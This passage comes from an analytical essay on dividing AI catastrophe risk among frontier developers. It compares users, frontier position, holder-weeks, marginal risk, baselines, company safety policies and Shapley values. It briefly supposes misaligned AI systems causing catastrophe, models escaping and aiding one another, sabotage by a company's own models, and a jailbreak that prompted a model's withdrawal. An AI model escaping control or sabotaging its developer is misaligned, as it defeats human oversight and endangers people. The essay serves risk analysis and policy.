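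Weighting works less well for internal models. If we use the weight of 31 and A's unreleased model accounts for a tenth of the total risk, each of A's 5,000 employees would have to count as about 6,000 ordinary users. Setting that weight requires an estimate of how dangerous the internal model is, and with that estimate there is no need to count its users.

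## Sharing out risk by position at the capability frontier

Compute and reach don't reflect timing. Two developers could have the same compute and the same number of users, yet one might have had a dangerous ability for a year and the other for a month. A rule based on position at the frontier accounts for this difference. It could assign the largest share of risk to the leader, because new dangers appear there first, or to fast followers, because they spread those dangers to more companies. In the three-developer example, A leads, B is close behind and C comes some months later.

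### The case for charging the leader

Suppose A's model is the first that can break into a bank's computers without human help. No bank has prepared for it, and A itself may not know the model can do this. Pilz, Heim and Brown (2025) warn in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* that some dangerous abilities may become apparent only after a model is widely available. They describe a "critical period" between the discovery of a dangerous ability and its spread to malicious actors, when society can build defences. A has more influence than anyone over how long that period lasts, because it decides whether to warn governments, limit access or publish the model's weights.

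A's success also helps its rivals. Once A has launched its model, B knows that the money it spends on a similar one won't be wasted. If B then catches up in seven weeks instead of the year it would otherwise have needed, A arguably bears some responsibility for the extra risk.

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, a new leading model, in June 2026. Three days later, the US government forced the company to withdraw it because of a *jailbreak*, a way of getting round a model's safeguards. In *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, the blogger thezvi seems to regard the jailbreak as unremarkable because experts who care enough can break any model. The episode is therefore better evidence of how governments react to a new leading model than of how dangerous such a model is in its first weeks.

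A leading developer can also use its head start to make everyone safer. In April 2026, Anthropic announced that Claude Mythos Preview could find software vulnerabilities on its own, and that partner organisations were already using it to fix bugs before the public release. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports that 21 notable organisations disclosed around 1,500 serious vulnerabilities that June, more than 3.5 times the monthly record before Mythos. We can't tell from this count how many of the vulnerabilities were found by AI, or how many others attackers found first. But if early access helped defenders, it also reduced the harm that later models from other companies could do, and assigning the leader extra risk for being first would ignore that reduction.

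### The case for charging fast followers

When only A has a dangerous ability, a government can deal with one company. Each follower adds another company whose security could fail, and Pilz and colleagues note that coordination and oversight get harder as more actors have the ability. An attacker needs a serious gap in only one developer's safeguards. If each developer has an independent 10 per cent chance of leaving such a gap, the chance that at least one does is 27 per cent with three developers and 65 per cent with ten.

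Followers may also be more careless than the leader. B can match A's abilities without matching its testing, monitoring or security, and might catch up by skipping them. Even a very cautious leader can't prevent this. Pilz and colleagues point out that even if a frontier developer shelves a model it recognises as uncontrollable, falling costs make it more likely that someone else will eventually build one.

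If A, the leader, tests its model properly and reports the results, biologists or security experts at least learn that a danger exists and can start work on defences. When B reproduces the ability seven weeks later, it adds a second source of danger but little new information about the hazard. This argument is weaker if A keeps its results secret, or if B's model fails in ways that A's doesn't.

The two cases conflict over who is responsible for the risk from B's copy. A made the copy easier to build, but B chose to build it. Attributing the full risk to each developer would count it twice.

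### How falling costs spread a capability

Pilz and colleagues offer a model of how an ability moves from the leader to everyone else. It starts with the money a developer invests in training, *i*. The price of hardware determines how many operations that money buys, and the efficiency of the developer's methods determines how well a model trained with those operations performs. Performance is therefore fₐ(fₕ(*i*)), where fₕ converts dollars into operations and fₐ converts operations into performance. Both improve over time, which has two effects:

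- The *access effect*: a given level of performance gets cheaper, so more developers can afford it.
- The *performance effect*: a given investment buys better performance, so developers that already spend the most can go further.

Suppose a dangerous ability, Capability X, appears once a model passes a certain level of performance. At first, nobody can afford to reach that level. As costs fall, the largest investor reaches it, then a mid-sized company, and eventually an individual. By then the largest investor has moved well past X and may have found a second dangerous ability, Y. The largest investor therefore keeps encountering new dangers first, even as X becomes available to everyone.

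The figures that Pilz and colleagues cite give a rough idea of the delays. The compute needed to train an image classifier to a given standard halved every nine months, and the computing power that a dollar buys doubled about every two years. Together, these trends would halve the cost of a given level of performance about every six and a half months. If A, B and C invest in the same proportions as their training compute (50, 40 and 10), B reaches X about nine weeks after A, and C about 15 months after A. If C's methods are three times as efficient as A's, C's delay falls to about five months.

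The abilities of language models have also spread quickly, though the trend may differ from the one for image classifiers. Epoch AI finds that Chinese models have trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with gaps ranging from four to 14 months. The best open models that can run on a consumer graphics chip are a year or less behind the frontier.

The simple model assumes that each developer's investment stays constant, that everyone gets the same improvements in efficiency, and that developers can use only the models they train themselves. The extended version of the paper (2023) relaxes all three assumptions. Leaders have increased their spending much faster than others. GPT-3 cost OpenAI about $4.6 million to train in 2020, while GPT-4 reportedly cost up to $100 million. Leaders have also become more secretive. OpenAI published details of GPT-2's design, data and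 algorithms in 2019, but almost none for GPT-4 in 2023. Both changes lengthen the lead, whereas paid access, published weights and theft let others use an ability without paying to develop it.

The lead also shrinks if performance hits a ceiling. Software could read handwritten digits with over 99 per cent accuracy by the early 2000s, so the biggest investors had little left to gain and everyone else could catch up. If a dangerous ability has such a ceiling, the risk will depend less over time on who developed it first and more on how many actors have it.

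Pilz and colleagues want governments to scrutinise the largest investors, because those companies encounter dangers first, and to prepare for those dangers to spread to others. Their model therefore supports part of each case, although they don't divide the risk between developers.

### How long anyone leads

The Epoch Capabilities Index combines more than 50 benchmarks into one score for each model. Epoch AI used it to measure how long each leading model held the top score. GPT-4 led for 352 days after its release in March 2023. Between February 2024 and June 2026, a new model took the lead 17 times, and the median time in the lead was about seven weeks. OpenAI's o1 led the longest in that period, at 98 days.

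Developers keep the lead for longer than individual models do, because a company's new model often replaces its own previous one at the top. In a later edition of Epoch's data, only nine of the 17 changes of top model moved the lead to a different developer. From the release of Claude 3 Opus in February 2024 to that of Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, OpenAI had the top model about 80 per cent of the time, Anthropic 15 per cent and Google DeepMind 5 per cent. A rule that assigned risk only to the current leader would have divided it in those proportions. The lead has continued to change since then. Globaia, which charts Epoch's data, counts 12 changes of developer between GPT-4 and November 2026, when Claude Fable 5.2 led.

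Some of these leads are too small to mean much. Epoch AI counts a new leader whenever a model beats the top score, even by less than the margin of error. It also recalculates every score as it adds new models and tests. In July 2026, GPT-5.5 Pro led Claude Fable 5 by 161.29 to 161.00. In the later edition, Fable 5 led by 162.48 to 161.71, but the 90 per cent interval around each score was about six points wide. Under a rule that assigns risk to the leading developer, that recalculation alone would have moved the risk from OpenAI to Anthropic.

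Different indices also rank different models first. In June 2026, Fable 5 topped the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, about five points ahead of GPT-5.5, the best model from any other company, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 costs twice as much*. The difference in rankings may be partly due to which version of GPT-5.5 is compared, since Epoch AI scores the standard version below both Fable 5 and GPT-5.5 Pro.

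Which model leads can also depend on the task. In figures published in Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's new Claude Fable and Mythos models deliver momentum ahead of IPO*, Fable 5.2 beat Google's Gemini 4 Carbon on a programming benchmark (69.9 to 61.2 per cent) but lost to it on a business workflow one (51.4 to 53.9 per cent).

### Counting holder-weeks

A less fragile measure is how long each developer has had a given dangerous ability, regardless of who leads. A *holder-week* is one week in which one developer has the ability. Suppose developer A reaches Capability X at the start of a year, B reaches it seven weeks later, and C releases an open-weight model with it ten weeks after B. C's 17-week delay is close to the four-month average lag that Epoch AI found for open-weight models since January 2026.

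Over the year, A has the ability for 52 weeks, B for 45 and C for 35, which makes 132 holder-weeks. If every holder-week is equally dangerous, the shares are about 39, 34 and 27 per cent. A's lead makes its share only slightly larger than B's, because both have the ability for most of the year.

The leader's case implies that the early weeks are more dangerous, because nobody has built defences yet. Suppose each holder-week in the first ten weeks of the year is five times as dangerous as a later one. A's total is then 10 × 5 + 42 = 92. B has the ability for only three of the dangerous weeks, so its total is 3 × 5 + 42 = 57. C gains the ability after those ten weeks, so its total stays at 35. The shares of A, B and C become 50, 31 and 19 per cent.

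| How dangerous each holder-week is | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal all year | 39% | 34% | 27% |
| 5 times higher in the first 10 weeks of the year | 50% | 31% | 19% |
| 10 times higher in the first 10 weeks of the year | 57% | 29% | 14% |
| 10 times higher in each developer's own first 10 weeks | 35% | 34% | 31% |

The developers' shares depend as much on the cause of the early danger as on its size. If the danger is high because the world has no defences, it falls for everyone as defences improve, and A accounts for most of the risk. If it is high because a developer's staff don't yet understand their new model, each follower goes through the same dangerous weeks after A does. The shares are then closer together, as the last row of the table shows.

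Timing alone can never make a follower's share larger than the leader's, because A has the ability in every week that B does. B's share can be larger only if its weeks with the ability are more dangerous than A's. If B copied the ability without the safeguards, so that each of its weeks was twice as dangerous, the shares would be 29 per cent for A, 51 for B and 20 for C. The dispute between the leader's case and the follower's case therefore depends on how quickly defences improve and how much worse the followers' safeguards are, both of which someone could try to estimate.

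The result also depends on when the count starts and stops. After 13 weeks, A's share is 68 per cent, B's is 32 and C's is zero. Over two years, the shares are 36, 34 and 30 per cent. If A had used the model internally for eight weeks before its release, and the count included those weeks, A's share over the longer period would be 43 per cent instead of 39.

### Why a lead is not sole possession

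A developer can lead an index while many others have the same dangerous ability. Epoch AI sets its scale so that GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, scores 150. In Epoch's later edition of the index, at least nine other developers had released a model that scored 150 or more by August 2026: Google DeepMind, Anthropic, xAI, Z.ai, Meta, Moonshot, Alibaba, Thinking Machines and DeepSeek.

OpenAI had the top model for more than three quarters of that year. But counting each developer's weeks from its first model to score 150 or above gives OpenAI only about a quarter of the holder-weeks. Nobody has shown that a score of 150 marks a dangerous ability, so these figures illustrate the method and don't estimate any developer's risk.

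The count is also sensitive to where the line falls. Claude Opus 4.5 scored 149.97 in November 2025, just below the line, so Anthropic's count starts with Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026 and its share is about 13 per cent. Lowering the line by 0.03 points would raise that share to about 17 per cent.

A general index can miss a dangerous ability. Epoch AI warns that a highly specialised model may get a low score despite being very capable in its field, and it publishes a separate index for cyber abilities. AlphaFold, which predicts protein structures, took about a thousandth as much training compute as GPT-3. Pilz and colleagues think similar tools could play a crucial role in developing biological weapons. The first developer with such an ability might rank far below the top of a general index, so a regulator would need a separate test and a separate count of holder-weeks for each dangerous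 ability.

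## Counting only the risk a developer adds to what rivals already pose

B's count of holder-weeks includes every week it has a dangerous ability, even if A has had the same ability all along. B could object that the world would have been almost as dangerous without it. On this view, a developer should answer only for its marginal risk, the amount it adds to the total risk.

### The case for counting only the difference

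To find out what someone caused, people usually ask what would have happened otherwise. In the earlier example, seven of the ten would-be attackers choose A's model, two choose C's and one chooses B's, and all have the same chance of success. If each attack counts against the developer whose model the attacker uses, A's share is 70 per cent. A's leave-one-out share is instead the fraction of the total risk that would disappear if A shut down and its seven attackers went to B or C. If those models helped them just as much, the total risk would stay the same, so A's marginal risk and leave-one-out share would both be zero. If switching halved their chance of success, A's leave-one-out share would be 35 per cent.

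A company needs a figure like this to decide what to do next. Suppose A could spend $100 million to stop its model from giving help that anyone can already get by downloading C's weights. If the spending would barely make the world safer, A could probably do more good with the money elsewhere.

Marginal risk is also easier to measure than absolute risk. Williams, Dreksler and colleagues (2025) explain in *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* that catastrophes are rare and depend heavily on context. There is therefore little evidence for any absolute probability, but two models can still be compared. In their policy brief, written for the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a research non-profit, they call marginal risk a sensible approach in general but object to the version in which a company compares itself with its competitors.

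### When nobody accounts for most of the risk

Leave-one-out shares can add up to far less than the total risk when several developers are each likely to cause the same disaster. Suppose A, B and C each have an independent 80 per cent chance of building an AI system capable of killing everyone. The first such system determines the outcome, because a safe one would prevent dangerous ones from following. There is a 90 per cent chance that the first system is *misaligned*, meaning that it pursues goals its developer didn't intend, in which case it causes a catastrophe.

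The chance that none of the three builds such a system is 0.2³, or 0.8 per cent. The total risk is therefore 0.992 × 0.9, or 89.28 per cent. Without one of the developers it is (1 − 0.2²) × 0.9, or 86.4 per cent. Each developer's leave-one-out share is the difference, 2.88 percentage points. The three shares add up to 8.64 points, less than a tenth of the total, and the other 80.64 points are not assigned to any developer.

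This is a case of overdetermination, in which any one of several developers would have been enough to cause the harm. One developer alone would create 72 points of risk, a second would add 14.4, and a third would add 2.88. The leave-one-out method treats every developer as the third, so it assigns each one 2.88 points.

The gap shrinks as the disaster becomes less likely:

| Chance that each developer builds the system | Total risk | Risk without one developer | Each leave-one-out share | The three shares as a part of the total |
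|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 2.67% | 1.79% | 0.88 points | 99% |
| 30% | 59.1% | 45.9% | 13.2 points | 67% |
| 80% | 89.3% | 86.4% | 2.9 points | 10% |

For rare and separate accidents, leave-one-out shares add up almost exactly to the total risk. But developers use similar methods, so their chances of success probably aren't independent. In the extreme case, there is an 80 per cent chance that all three succeed, and otherwise all three fail. The total risk is then 72 per cent with either three developers or two, so every leave-one-out share is zero.

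An insurance pool that charged developers by these shares would collect a tenth of what it needed in the 80 per cent case and nothing in the extreme case. It could scale the shares up to total 100 per cent, which would give each developer a third in the 80 per cent case. But the scaled shares would no longer measure the difference each developer makes, and scaling is impossible in the extreme case because every share is zero.

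### Can a careful developer lower the total?

A developer's marginal risk can also be negative. Suppose A is much more careful than its rivals, B and C, so its system would have a 50 per cent chance of being safe, compared with 10 per cent for either of theirs. Each developer is still 80 per cent likely to build a system, and all three are equally likely to be first. The total risk is about 76 per cent with A and 86 per cent without it. A's entry lowers the risk because its system may arrive before a more dangerous one.

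In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei, who runs Anthropic, defends a version of this idea. He argues that when many companies can build powerful AI, the way they build it matters enormously, and that the odds of a good or bad outcome are not fixed. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (February 2026) adds that a company at the frontier can make safety practices cheap enough for rivals to copy and can tell governments what its models can do.

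The argument depends heavily on how likely the rivals are to succeed. If each of the three developers is 80 per cent likely to build the system, A lowers the total risk if its system has more than about a 19 per cent chance of being safe. That threshold rises to about 70 per cent if each developer is 30 per cent likely to succeed, and to about 99 per cent if each is 1 per cent likely, because A is then mostly adding a danger that probably wouldn't have existed. The case for a careful entrant is therefore strong only if someone else will almost certainly build the system anyway.

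These figures also assume that A's entry doesn't affect its rivals. In the February report, Anthropic admits that it may speed up its own rivals. They might train on its models' outputs, learn its methods through leaks, or attract more investment because Anthropic has shown that AI makes money. Anthropic says the effect of faster progress on overall risk isn't obvious, and treats this as a meaningful caveat to its conclusion that its own risks are low.

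The blogger thezvi, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, objects that Anthropic encourages others to race towards superintelligence as well as towards better safety practices, and that its own practices are still badly inadequate. He adds that it could set a good example from second place. Part of Amodei's evidence that rivals copy good practices is an anecdote. He asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's practices won them over, and says those companies almost always become more interested in those practices. That may well be true, but a company can become more interested in a practice without measurably reducing catastrophic risk.

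### Which world to compare with

Williams and colleagues list several possible baselines: human performance without the model, the world at some earlier date, the company's own previous model, and a competitor's model. The choice can matter more than anything about the new model. Suppose the yearly risk of an engineered pandemic will be 0.8 per cent once A releases its new model:

| Baseline world | Risk in that world | Marginal risk of A's new model |
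|---|---|---|
| No AI | 0.1% | 0.7 points |
| Only the AI models of 2023 | 0.2% | 0.6 points |
| AI as it stood when A launched its last model | 0.5% | 0.3 points |
| AI as it stands now, including rivals' best models | 0.7% | 0.1 points |

Developer A can truthfully report any of the four figures. *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* (Alaga and Chen, 2025) divides baselines into two kinds. A *pre-AI* baseline leaves out modern AI, for example by allowing only the technology of 2023. A *post-AI* baseline includes the most dangerous models already available. Alaga and Chen found that developers' safety policies don't consistently specify which kind they use.

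Their main worry about post-AI baselines is that every release raises the baseline for the next one. Suppose developers A, B and C each release four models a year, and every release adds 0.1 points to the yearly risk. No developer reports a marginal risk above 0.1 points, yet the risk is 1.2 points higher by the end of the year. A company could also split a 0.4-point increase across four releases, each of which would look acceptable. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, has warned of the same problem, which it calls "risk creep".

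Developers can keep the accumulated increase visible by also reporting risk against a fixed baseline. Alaga and Chen ask developers to state their baseline, disclose more about what drives the risk, and prepare to reduce total risk before it becomes unacceptable. Lawmakers can also fix a baseline. SB 53 in effect sets a pre-AI one, because its exemption for public information doesn't cover what rivals' models provide.

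A fixed baseline stops the creep, but the developers' figures may not add up to the total increase in risk. Suppose A's and B's models would each raise the risk from 0.1 to 0.7 per cent, and having both is no worse than having one. Each developer then reports 0.6 percentage points, for a total of 1.2, which is twice the actual increase. A post-AI baseline would have given the first developer 0.6 points and the second zero.

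Anthropic uses both kinds of baseline in the same policy. A model meets the policy's threshold for novel biological and chemical weapons if a well-funded team could use it in place of a scarce, world-leading specialist whom the team would "otherwise" have to recruit. A footnote's example of "otherwise" is a world with only the best AI models of 2023. The policy's argument from marginal risk, however, uses a post-AI baseline.

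### What company policies allow

Thirteen organisations had published safety frameworks by October 2025, when Williams and colleagues surveyed them. At least six referred, explicitly or implicitly, to risk relative to competitors:

| Company | Version | What it provided |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | May 2025 | It might lower required safeguards if another developer passed a danger threshold, or was about to, without equivalent measures |
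| OpenAI | April 2025 | It could adjust safeguards if a rival's highly capable model lacked comparable ones |
| Google DeepMind | September 2025 | It could adjust security for a model no more capable than public models with weaker security |
| Meta | February 2025 | A model reached the "critical" risk threshold only if the threat would not occur without that particular model |
| Microsoft | February 2025 | It considered how much a model added to available tools, including open-weight models |
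| Amazon | February 2025 | It considered how much a model added to public research and existing tools |

Meta's test is close to the leave-one-out method and has the same problem with overdetermination. If two companies released equally dangerous models, either model alone could be enough to cause the disaster, so on a literal reading of the test neither would be critical. Williams and colleagues say it is unclear how Meta applied the test in practice.

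OpenAI attached the most conditions. It had to confirm rigorously that the rival's model was dangerous and poorly protected, judge that the change wouldn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and announce it publicly. It also had to keep its own safeguards stronger than the rival's and share information to support that claim.

Anthropic's first policy, in 2023, allowed it to loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless rival on course to cause a global catastrophe, and only in consultation with governments. The 2024 and 2025 versions were more permissive but required Anthropic to acknowledge the overall risk and press the US government to act. The version that took effect in July 2026 no longer contains the commitment on absolute risk, on the grounds that if a careful developer paused, careless ones would set the pace.

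In its place are rules about disclosure and approval. Anthropic must acknowledge when its models pose significant risks in absolute terms, even if they add little to the risk from everyone else's. If it finds that the industry-wide risk is high, and justifies going ahead partly by its marginal risk, it must not only compare itself with competitors but also explain:

- how the comparison affected its assessment;
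- what benefits would come from continuing;
- what it has done to warn the public and press for regulation.

The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must approve a report that relies heavily on marginal risk. They hear of other reports only after the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer have approved them. Anthropic can still release a dangerous model if all four agree. As thezvi notes in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the company can also change the policy at any time, so the arrangement depends on trusting Anthropic.

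Other commitments in the same policy hold Anthropic to a stricter standard depending on where its competitors stand. If every rival with a "highly capable" model can make a strong case that it has contained catastrophic risk, Anthropic must match or exceed their precautions, and delay its own work until it can. If Anthropic alone has such a model, or soon will, and has clear evidence that no rival is close, it must delay as needed until it can make the same case.

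A highly capable model is one that crosses Anthropic's threshold for automating AI research, so these commitments may soon matter. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that Anthropic told investors on 10 November 2026 that it had met the threshold, judging by the models it expects to build and its overall rate of progress. A day earlier, Anthropic had said its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold, though it called that assessment uncertain.

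### Marginal risk in the Risk Reports

In its February report, Anthropic set out to assess both the marginal and the "absolute" risk of each threat. Marginal risk was what its systems added to the risk from other developers' systems. "Absolute" risk was the level the whole industry would pose if every developer had models and practices like Anthropic's, though the term usually covers only the company's own systems.

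However, the summary gives each threat a single rating that doesn't separate the two. Anthropic rated the risk from automated research as very low. It rated the risks from sabotage by its own models and from help with known types of chemical and biological weapon as "very low but not negligible", and the risk from help with novel types as "low", with substantial uncertainty. It concluded that its work passed a cost-benefit test for society. Because it judged the risks low, it didn't have to argue that rivals made them unavoidable. It said its section on the benefits of staying at the frontier might matter more if the risks rose.

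According to thezvi's *Anthropic Risk Report*, Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) again covers both absolute and marginal risk from its models as of 15 July. METR, an outside evaluator, agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that catastrophic risk from automated research was low at that date, but added that the models may already have crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

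The August report also corrected the February one, raising Anthropic's assessment of the risk its models posed in February from "very low" to "low". The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes how Anthropic had overlooked the platforms on which contractors rate its models' answers. Anthropic thinks the gap very probably caused no real-world harm, but says it makes other undiscovered gaps more likely. A company that can miss a gap this large in its own safeguards is unlikely to judge a competitor's accurately from outside.

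### Three things a company would have to show

Williams and colleagues break the claim that a company can safely match a weaker rival into three steps, and find serious problems with each.

First, the company must show that the rival's model has the dangerous ability. This is hard even for its own models. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stricter safeguards in 2025, it was still working out whether the model needed them. A company assessing a rival's model may have to rely on published test results, which can be incomplete, exaggerated or hard to compare. If it overestimates the rival's model, it may weaken its own safeguards in response to a danger that doesn't exist.

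The company must then show that the rival's safeguards are weaker. Developers keep some safeguards secret, and some safeguards can't be seen in a model's answers. Two companies can also be equally well protected by different methods. Competitive pressure may make a company too ready to believe that its rivals are careless.

Finally, it must show that lowering its own safeguards wouldn't meaningfully increase the total risk. For deliberate misuse, Williams and colleagues name three conditions, which they say aren't a complete list: attackers must already know about the rival's dangerous model, be able to switch to it easily, and gain nothing from using the two models together.

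Suppose C's model has no safeguards, while A's equally capable model blocks every attacker. Each of the ten attackers has a 0.1 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe in a year with an unguarded model. A is considering removing its safeguards:

| Situation | Risk while A keeps its safeguards | Risk after A removes them |
|---|---|---|
| All ten know of C's model and can use it | 1.0% | 1.0% |
| Three don't know of C's model or can't run it | 0.7% | 1.0% |
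| As above, and using both models doubles an attacker's chance | 0.7% | 1.7% |

A's claim that it adds nothing holds only in the first row. Williams and colleagues consider the first two conditions questionable. Switching is probably easy in most cases, but an attacker used to a simple chatbot might struggle to run downloaded weights, and might not know which model is the most dangerous. They think the third is unlikely to hold, because models with different strengths can do more harm when used together.

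The claim is weaker still for accidents, which depend on how many people use an unsafe model. If C has poor safeguards and 10 million users, 10 million people are exposed. If B, which has 70 million users, lowers its safeguards to match, that number rises to 80 million. A second unsafe model also adds to the risk of losing control. If two models each have a 1 per cent chance of escaping, the chance that at least one escapes is almost 2 per cent, and escaped models might also help each other.

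### Should the least careful developer set the standard?

When each company compares itself with its rivals, one careless company can lower the standard for all of them. Suppose company A's safeguards stop 95 per cent of attacks, B's stop 90 per cent and C's stop 50 per cent. If the rule only required them to do better than C, A and B could both weaken their safeguards to 51 per cent. Williams and colleagues doubt that a regulator would let an airline cut safety measures because a competitor had killed more passengers. European transport rules also use comparisons, but they require a new system to be at least as safe as the best existing ones.

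One defense is that OpenAI's conditions also ruled out any change that meaningfully raised the overall risk. That is a real limit, but OpenAI would judge for itself whether it had stayed within it, with poor information about its rivals and a commercial interest in the answer. A better defense is that a company gains little by keeping expensive safeguards if every attacker can go elsewhere. The first row of the table above supports this, but a company would need good evidence that its own situation matched that row.

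A company's share under this comparison can also fall because its rivals become less safe. If switching halves the success of A's seven attackers because of C's safeguards, A's leave-one-out share is 35 per cent. If C then removes those safeguards, A's share falls to zero, even though A's model is no safer.

If everyone can use the same excuse, it can leave nobody responsible. Williams and colleagues describe a worker exposed to asbestos at five mines, where exposure at any two is enough to cause a fatal cancer. Each mine's operator could argue that the worker would have fallen ill without the exposure at its mine. Some courts would hold all five operators liable anyway.

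Defenders of measuring marginal risk can reply that courts assign blame after the harm, whereas a company deciding what to do next has to take its rivals as they are. This is a good reply when the company can't influence them. But in the example with three developers, each would remove only 2.88 points of risk by stopping alone, while if all three agreed to stop, they would remove 89.28 points, 31 times as much. In February, Anthropic asked what the risk would be if every developer behaved as it does, which at least draws attention to the larger figure.

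A company that relies on its rivals' conduct may also be taking a legal risk. Williams and colleagues point out that a company that introduces a safeguard and later weakens it to match a competitor will struggle to argue in court that the harm was unforeseeable.

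## Formulas that divide the whole risk among all developers

In the example where three developers are each 80 per cent likely to build a deadly system, the leave-one-out shares added up to less than a tenth of the total risk. Other formulas divide the whole risk among the developers. The best known is the Shapley value, which gives each of the three developers 29.76 of the 89.28 points, compared with a leave-one-out share of 2.88.

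### Why the shares should add up

A common insurance pool and a cap on the industry's total risk both need shares that add up to the whole. A rule that divides the whole risk also keeps developers from avoiding a charge by blaming one another.

Leave-one-out shares can add up to more than the total risk, as well as less. Suppose an attacker has a 1 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe, but only with both A's model and B's. Removing either model removes the whole risk, so A and B each get a share of 1 percentage point, and the shares add up to twice the total risk.

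It isn't obvious that shares of responsibility must add up to 100 per cent, though. If two arsonists each light a fire big enough to burn down a house, many people would hold both fully responsible and accept a total of 200 per cent. Shares that add up are also no use in deciding whether developer A should shut down, because that decision depends only on the difference A makes to the risk. The requirement comes from budgeting and insurance, and it matters only as much as those uses do.

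### How the Shapley value works

The mathematician Lloyd Shapley proposed his formula in 1953 as a way to divide what a group produces among its members. For risk, imagine that the developers arrive one at a time in a random order, and that each answers for the risk it adds on arrival. A developer's Shapley value is the average of that amount over every possible order. In the notation of Hagan, Lesniewski and colleagues (2021), in *Portfolio risk allocation through Shapley value*, slightly simplified:

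Shᵢ = (1/n!) × Σ [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)]

Here *n* is the number of developers, *S* is the group that arrived before developer *i*, and *v(S)* is the risk if only the developers in *S* existed. The sum runs over all *n*! orders of arrival.

In the 80 per cent example, a developer adds 72 points if it arrives first, 14.4 if second and 2.88 if third. Each position is equally likely, so each developer gets the average, 29.76 points. If the three developers all succeed or all fail together, the total is 72 points and each gets 24, whereas leave-one-out gave each of them zero. In the example of the attacker who needs both models, A and B get half a point each.

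Shapley proved that only one formula meets a short list of requirements. Tarashev, Borio and Tsatsaronis (2010), in *Attributing systemic risk to individual institutions*, give them in a form that suits risk:

- The shares add up to the total.
- Names don't matter, so two developers in identical positions get identical shares.
- A developer that carries no risk gets a share of zero.
- If someone combines several measures of risk into a weighted average, each developer's share is the same weighted average of its shares under the separate measures.

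The last requirement is useful when nobody knows which risk model is right. If B's share is 4 points under one model and 8 under another, and a regulator trusts both models equally, B's overall share is the average, 6 points.

These requirements also imply that any two developers split the effect of their overlap equally, which is more debatable. Suppose A has a 10 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe and B has an independent 5 per cent chance. The total is 14.5 per cent instead of 15, because there is a 0.5 per cent chance that both would have caused it. The Shapley value subtracts 0.25 percentage points from each developer's share, leaving 9.75 and 4.75. Someone could reasonably prefer to divide the 14.5 points two to one, which gives 9.67 and 4.83. That division also sums to the total, but it breaks the requirement about weighted averages.

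### When the choice of rule matters

If a third developer, C, has an independent 1 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe, the total risk is 1 − 0.9 × 0.95 × 0.99, or 15.36 per cent.

| Rule | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer's own chance | 10 points | 5 points | 1 point |
| Leave-one-out | 9.41 points | 4.46 points | 0.86 points |
| Shapley value | 9.70 points | 4.73 points | 0.93 points |

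The leave-one-out shares add up to about 96 per cent of the total risk, and both the leave-one-out rule and the Shapley value give A a little under two thirds of the risk they assign. An insurer could use either rule here without much complaint from the developers. The two rules give very different results when harm is overdetermined, as in the 80 per cent example, where the Shapley value is more than ten times the leave-one-out share.

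Overdetermination can occur at any level of total risk, even a low one, because it depends on whether developers can replace one another's models. Suppose the ten would-be attackers from earlier, seven of whom choose A's model, together create a 1 per cent yearly risk. If every attacker could do just as well with any other model, any one developer would be enough to create the whole 1 per cent. A's share would then be 70 per cent if we count attackers, 33 per cent by the Shapley value and zero by leave-one-out.

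When harm depends on crossing a threshold, a developer's share of the risk can also differ from its share of users. Suppose a shared fault would be catastrophic only if it hit more than half of all users, and three developers have 45, 35 and 20 per cent of them. No developer has more than half of the users alone, but any two together do, so each has a Shapley value of one third. *Using Shapley's asymmetric power index to measure banks' contributions to systemic risk* (Garratt, Webber and Willison) applies a generalised Shapley value to a similar problem, in which one bank's losses can push the whole banking system past a critical point.

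### How finance divides risk among banks

Bank regulators have a problem much like the one in AI, because they worry about the whole financial system but have to set capital requirements one bank at a time. The Bank of England let Barings fail in 1995 because it expected no material effect on other banks, whereas US authorities rescued the insurer AIG in 2008 because its failure could have damaged the whole economy.

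Tarashev, Borio and Tsatsaronis (2009), in *The systemic importance of financial institutions*, used the Shapley value to divide risk among 20 large international institutions. Their measure of total risk was *expected shortfall*, the average loss in the worst 0.2 per cent of outcomes. To calculate it, they measured each institution's size by its liabilities, derived its chance of default and its exposure to shocks that hit everyone from share prices, and assumed that creditors would lose 55 per cent of what they were owed in every default.

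The largest institution contributed the most risk. But the fourth-largest contributor was one of the smallest institutions and the least exposed to common shocks. It ranked so high because it was comparatively likely to default. Tarashev and colleagues concluded that no single driver was a fully satisfactory proxy for an institution's importance. This suggests that dividing AI risk by compute or users alone would also be inaccurate, although we can't estimate how inaccurate from data on 20 banks in 2007.

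In the banking model, banks that are exposed to the same shocks make the system riskier, because several can fail at once and their losses add up. This finding doesn't apply to an AI catastrophe that kills everyone, which can happen only once. In the 80 per cent example, the total risk is 72 per cent if the three developers succeed or fail together, and 89.28 per cent if their chances are independent. For smaller disasters that can happen several times, the banking result is probably the better guide.

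### Contributing to a disaster or taking part in one

Tarashev and colleagues (2010) separate a bank's *contribution* to systemic risk from its *participation* in systemic events. Contribution is how much the bank adds to the risk of each possible group of banks. Participation is the loss the bank is expected to produce once a systemic event has happened. They recommend using contribution to set rules that limit total risk, and participation to set fair insurance premiums. Each measure, summed across all banks, equals the total risk.

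The difference is large in the version of the 80 per cent example where A is more careful than its rivals and its system has a 50 per cent chance of being safe. For AI, we can measure participation as the chance of a catastrophe that comes through a developer's own system:

| Rule | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out | −10.3 points | 8.9 points | 8.9 points |
| Shapley value | 8.3 points | 33.9 points | 33.9 points |
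| Participation | 16.5 points | 29.8 points | 29.8 points |

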